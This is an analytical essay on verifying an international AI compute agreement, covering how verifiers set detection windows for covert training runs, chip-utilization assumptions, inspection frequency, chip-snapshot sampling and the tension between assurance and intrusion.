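Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate seems hard to reconcile with training runs that last months. One commenter asked why a covert project would need more than ten years if an open race would reach superintelligence about a year after the point at which the pause begins.

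The project argues that computing power speeds up research as well as training. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research and development, so the covert project has about 1/200 as much research compute as everyone else combined. The project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute makes progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

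Suppose the leading developer in an open race had a tenth of the world's research compute. The covert project would then have a twentieth as much as that developer. Extending the project's rule to a 20-fold cut makes progress about ten times slower (range 5 to 15), so a year of the leading developer's work would take the covert project about a decade. The one-tenth share is an assumption made for this calculation, and the rule may not hold for such a large cut. But the estimate shows how a violator could finish a dangerous training run within a year and still be many years from superintelligence.

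Commenters objected that most GPUs break after about five years, which would badly hurt a covert project with no new supply. At the permanent failure rates used earlier, 10% and 30% a year, 37% and 5% of the chips respectively would still work after a decade. Such losses would matter greatly for a ten-year research programme but hardly at all for a run of a few months.

The other objection was that researchers might discover and publish a far more efficient algorithm, which would make even a small stock of chips dangerous. The project replied that Plan A includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that it deliberately relies on adding chips because, unlike algorithms, they don't spread to covert projects. But steady algorithmic progress could also create this danger. If the operations needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, then after two years, matching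 Astra on 500,000 H100-equivalents would take 7 to 20 days, before applying any slowdown factors.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, also argues that smuggled chips wouldn't let a covert project keep up with the open ones. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he estimates that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that countries could declare.

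Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes those declared data centres as the greater concern. It argues that by the 2030s, many companies and countries would have enough chips and good enough software for a very fast intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. A single project that secretly started one could reach superintelligence within a week. In that case, N would include chips that inspectors had already counted, and an estimate based only on undeclared chips would be far too long.

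## Choosing high or low utilization when setting a detection window

A verifier needs an estimate of a run's length mainly to set a deadline. The detection window is the time the verifier has to find and stop a forbidden run before it finishes, so every step has to fit inside it:

**Time between checks + time to confirm + time to act < shortest plausible run**

A check is anything that would reveal the run, such as an inspection or a reading of chip logs. The whole interval between checks counts, because a run could begin the day after one. Confirming means establishing that a suspicious finding is a forbidden run, and acting means stopping that run. The time needed to stop it depends on politics and law, so the calculation treats it as a given number. In the examples below, confirming takes 7 days and acting takes 14.

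The condition assumes that a check never misses a run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives 90% confidence as an example of what a verifier might accept. If each check has an independent 90% chance of catching a run, a verifier who wants a 99% chance needs two checks before the deadline, which halves the interval between checks.

### Optimistic for whom?

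Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP and a violator has 5,000 H100-equivalents.

| End-to-end utilization | Length of the run | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 23 days | The full 16-bit peak, with no losses |
| 50% | 47 days | About the best a very good team could hope for |
| 35% | 67 days | High end of the large public runs |
| 13% | 180 days | Beam |

Higher utilization lets a violator finish training sooner, which leaves the verifier less time to detect the run. Assuming 13% utilization is cautious for an engineer who has to promise a delivery date. But a verifier who used the same figure would set a 180-day window, and a team that achieved 35% would finish 113 days before it closed.

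Words like "optimistic" and "conservative" are therefore ambiguous. Scher and colleagues call their 50% utilization optimistic because it assumes fast training. They use the figure to limit unmonitored chips, so it is the cautious choice for a verifier.

The slowdown factors for covert clusters work the same way. A verifier who multiplies the duration by 2.7 is assuming that the violator has poor networks, mixed chips and scattered sites. Without evidence of these handicaps, factors close to 1.0 are safer for setting a deadline. Harack and colleagues likewise deliberately assume that training across many data centres will lose little efficiency, so that their verification proposals would still work even if little is lost.

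### The cautious choice depends on the question

| Question | Cautious assumption | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How soon could the run finish? | High utilization | 47 days at 50% |
| How much could the cluster have computed in 60 days? | High | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% |
| Has it definitely crossed the limit after 60 days? | Low | No: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 13% |
| How many undeclared chips are tolerable with checks every 90 days? | High | 2,100 at 50% |
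| Would the violator expect to finish in time? | The violator's own estimate | Perhaps 110 days |

The second and third rows concern the same cluster but lead to different decisions. Inspectors who find chips that have been training for 60 days should assume a finished model may exist and search for it, but they shouldn't yet accuse the owner of crossing the limit. Even the low figure assumes the chips were training the whole time.

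For such ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually, from requests for clarification to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Each step uses up part of the detection window.

Scher and colleagues would let parties go at most 90 days without updating their chip registers. Adding 21 days to confirm and act gives a detection window of 111 days. At 50% utilization, the tolerable stock would be 2,100 H100-equivalents, which would need the whole window to finish the training run. At 13% utilization, it would be 8,100.

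This difference affects whether the limit looks enforceable. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but are unsure about those with 1,000. At 13% utilization, inspectors would mostly need to find sites with close to 10,000 chips, while at 50% they would need to find much smaller ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They argue that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these to become unworkable. By their reading of Epoch AI's data, hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. This is far more than either tolerable stock, but the chips are probably spread among many owners.

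If the stock of chips is large enough, no inspection schedule works, because the run finishes within the 21 days needed to confirm and act. At 50% utilization, this happens above about 11,000 H100-equivalents. Better algorithms can also shorten a run to less than 21 days when the concern is a capability rather than a fixed number of operations. If the operations needed fell threefold, the 47-day run on 5,000 chips would take 16 days. The verifier would then have to respond faster or find smaller stocks.

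The last row of the table is about deterrence, which depends on what the violator believes. A violator unsure of its utilization might plan on a run of about 110 days, near the middle of the range, and give up if it expected to be caught sooner. But a violator can measure its speed in a short trial, and one that found it could finish in 50 days might go ahead. The violators who proceed would therefore tend to be faster than average, which is a reason to base the window on a higher utilization than is typical.

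### Choosing a percentile

The verifier can miss a run entirely if the window is too long, but a window that is too short makes checks cost more, reveal more secrets and cause more false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that physical inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring, so shortening the interval means sending people more often.

The next table is based on a lognormal distribution of utilization, with 13% and 35% as the limits of a 90% range. The last column shows the chance that a run finishes before the verifier can stop it, if the run begins just after a check.

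| Window | Basis | Time left between checks | Checks per year | Chance of missing the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 days | 100% utilization | 2.4 days | 152 | Almost none |
| 47 days | 50% utilization | 26 days | 14 | 0.2% |
| 67 days | 5th percentile of duration | 46 days | 8 | 5% |
| 110 days | Median | 89 days | 4 | 50% |
| 180 days | 95th percentile | 159 days | 2 | 95% |

To choose a row, a verifier can compare the cost of extra checks with the harm they prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone attempts a run.

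- Moving from the median to the 5th percentile adds about 4 checks a year and lowers the yearly chance of a missed run from 5% to 0.5%. This is worthwhile if a missed run would do as much harm as the cost of about 90 checks.
- Moving from there to 50% utilization adds about 6 checks and lowers the chance to about 0.02%. This is worthwhile if a missed run is as bad as about 1,300 checks.
- Moving to 100% adds 138 checks to remove the remaining 0.02%. A missed run would have to be as bad as about 600,000 checks.

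The burden of a check includes intrusion and false alarms as well as money. A verifier who considers a missed run between 1,300 and 600,000 times as bad as one check should choose the 47-day window. The 0.2% chance is the least certain number, because nobody has enough utilization data to know the shape of the distribution's tail. If the true chance were 2%, setting the window for 100% utilization would be worthwhile once a missed run was as bad as about 70,000 checks. Some governments would put the harm above that for a model that could cause a global catastrophe.

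Even then, 152 checks a year would probably not be the best use of the money. Confirming and acting in 11 days instead of 21 would let the verifier keep the 47-day window with only 10 checks a year. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, so travel needn't take much of those 11 days.

The lower numbers have some precedent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. Fourteen is a similar number, although an AI verifier might need that many at each suspected site.

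These percentiles reflect only the uncertainty about utilization. When the number of chips is also uncertain, both should go into one distribution of durations.

Assuming 100% utilization makes sense for ruling out a violation, because a cluster that couldn't have reached the compute limit even at full speed can't have broken it. Inspectors should use the peak speed of the fastest number format suitable for training, since a chip running in 8-bit can exceed its 16-bit peak.

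### When the clock starts and stops

The detection window starts at the last check that would have revealed the run. If that check showed that the violator had no undeclared chips, the violator would still need time to assemble some. A verifier can't count on that time, because the chips might be ready a day later.

In the 47-day example, a run that has been going for 20 days has 27 left. After setting aside 21 days to confirm and act, the verifier has only 6 days to decide where to look.

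The end of the detection window is harder to define. For a compute limit, the window ends when the run crosses 10^25 FLOP. A polished model would come later, after further training, but a dangerous checkpoint could come earlier. If a checkpoint with half the planned operations were already dangerous, the window would shrink to 23 days at 50% utilization, leaving about two days between checks. The limit should then be lower, because the verifier would otherwise be enforcing a deadline that comes before any violation.

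A training run can continue after inspectors shut down its cluster if a copy of the latest checkpoint survives. If they shut it down after 30 days, for example, the run has done 64% of its work, and a second cluster of the same size could finish the rest in about 17 days. The time to act should therefore include the time needed to secure the checkpoints. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a party that discovers a forbidden run must report and halt it, and the run can resume only if the agreement's technical body approves. For such a rule to work, the operations already used to train a model must still count after a restart, wherever it happens.

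In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) similarly distinguishes information from warning. If the other parties find a run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they learn what happened too late to prevent it.

### What verification studies assume

Shavit proposes that AI chips save snapshots of a model's parameters at random times. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check whether the snapshots match the training that the chips' owner declared. To calculate how many chips to inspect, Shavit assumes that a violator uses every chip at full speed.

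If each inspected chip has a chance *x* of revealing the run, the chance that *s* chips all fail to reveal it is (1 − *x*)^*s*. To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors need

***s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *x*)**

Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP.

1. At full speed, the run would occupy about 3,860 chips, or 3.9% of the total.
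2. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^−3, or 95%.
3. Multiplying the two gives *x* ≈ 3.7%.
4. The sample is then ln(0.1)/ln(0.963), or about 62 chips every 30 days.

A run at lower utilization would need more chips to finish in the same time, so it would be easier to catch. Inspectors would need to sample 31 chips at 50% utilization, 21 at 35% and 7 at 13%. Assuming 100% therefore adds little work here, since they would inspect 62 chips out of 100,000 instead of the 21 needed at 35%. But with inspection intervals, the same assumption raised the number of checks from 14 a year to 152, because confirming and acting already took up most of the window.

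A violator gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Each chip is then less likely to be in the run, but inspectors get more chances to sample the run's chips, and Shavit calculates that the chance of detection falls by less than 5%. Shavit estimates that catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

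This method is of limited use for a detection window because it covers only chips that the verifier knows about and guarantees detection within 30 days of a run's end, not before it. The guarantee also applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot saved before a run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation. To catch runs before they finish, Shavit suggests setting the target at a fraction of the real limit and sampling continuously. With a target of a quarter of the limit, inspectors in the example would need to sample about 250 chips every 30 days.

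Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its 8-bit peak. This equals its full 16-bit peak, so their assumption is almost identical to Shavit's, though it looks less extreme. At 35% of the 16-bit peak, a cluster would need about 46 H100-equivalents to match the speed of the 16 in their calculation. The stricter 16-chip limit is safer, but it brings many more small clusters under inspection.

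Baker and colleagues use utilization to check declared data centres, a method they call compute accounting. The verifier calculates how many chip-hours the declared training should have taken and compares that with the hours the chips were active. Scher and Thiergart say the aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The cautious assumption is again high utilization, because a violator who trained more efficiently than the verifier assumed could use the spare hours for something else.

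Assuming high utilization can make honest developers look guilty. Beam's MFU averaged 18%. If a verifier assumed 50%, the declared training would account for only about a third of the active chip-hours, and the rest would seem enough for a secret run about twice the size of Beam. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming the best utilization achievable in practice, not a large overestimate, and perhaps helping developers reach it. They say about 50% is already common, but most recent figures for large sparse models are well below that. Estimating utilization separately for each type of model and chip would cause fewer false alarms.

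Wasil and colleagues say detection should be "early", meaning before a country gains any meaningful advantage from a violation, and "reliable", meaning very likely to happen. They suggest estimating operations from a data centre's energy use, but warn that such a coarse estimate might reveal only large violations.

### More assurance, more intrusion

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. Data that prove compliance can also reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a state can mobilise its chips. States restrict access to protect these secrets, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand more access, and the cycle repeats. Better analysis of the same data can expose more secrets as well as more violations.

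Daley's main example is the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt was acceptable. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

In the example with 5,000 chips, three evenly spaced checks a year would have about an 81% chance of missing a run, and seven would have about a 9% chance. Negotiators can use a calculation like this to see the risk that comes with each number of checks, but they still have to decide which risk to accept. Someone who wanted to block an agreement could also misuse the calculation by insisting on 100% utilization and then objecting that 152 checks a year are intolerable.

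The main reply is that verification can reveal less than Daley fears. Harack and colleagues propose special-purpose devices in data centres and a jointly verified facility that analyses the data privately. Baker and colleagues describe similar facilities, which would take in a lot of sensitive data but release little more than a verdict on compliance. Automatic monitoring during training could also cut the time between checks to almost zero without constant visits.

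Daley accepts part of this reply and recommends that rival states test such systems together before their negotiating positions harden. But nobody has shown that the systems would protect secrets from a determined state, and Daley expects them only to slow the cycle. Scher and Thiergart suggest that more physical access can often substitute for the systems until they are ready, but this would make the problem of intrusion worse.

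The reply is also much stronger for declared data centres than for covert clusters, which would have no monitoring devices installed. A verifier still has to find covert clusters through intelligence and inspections of suspected sites, some of which will turn out not to contain one. The number of inspections a state will accept may limit the interval more than any estimate of utilization does. If so, the verifier has to compensate by acting faster or by reducing the number of chips that could be missing.
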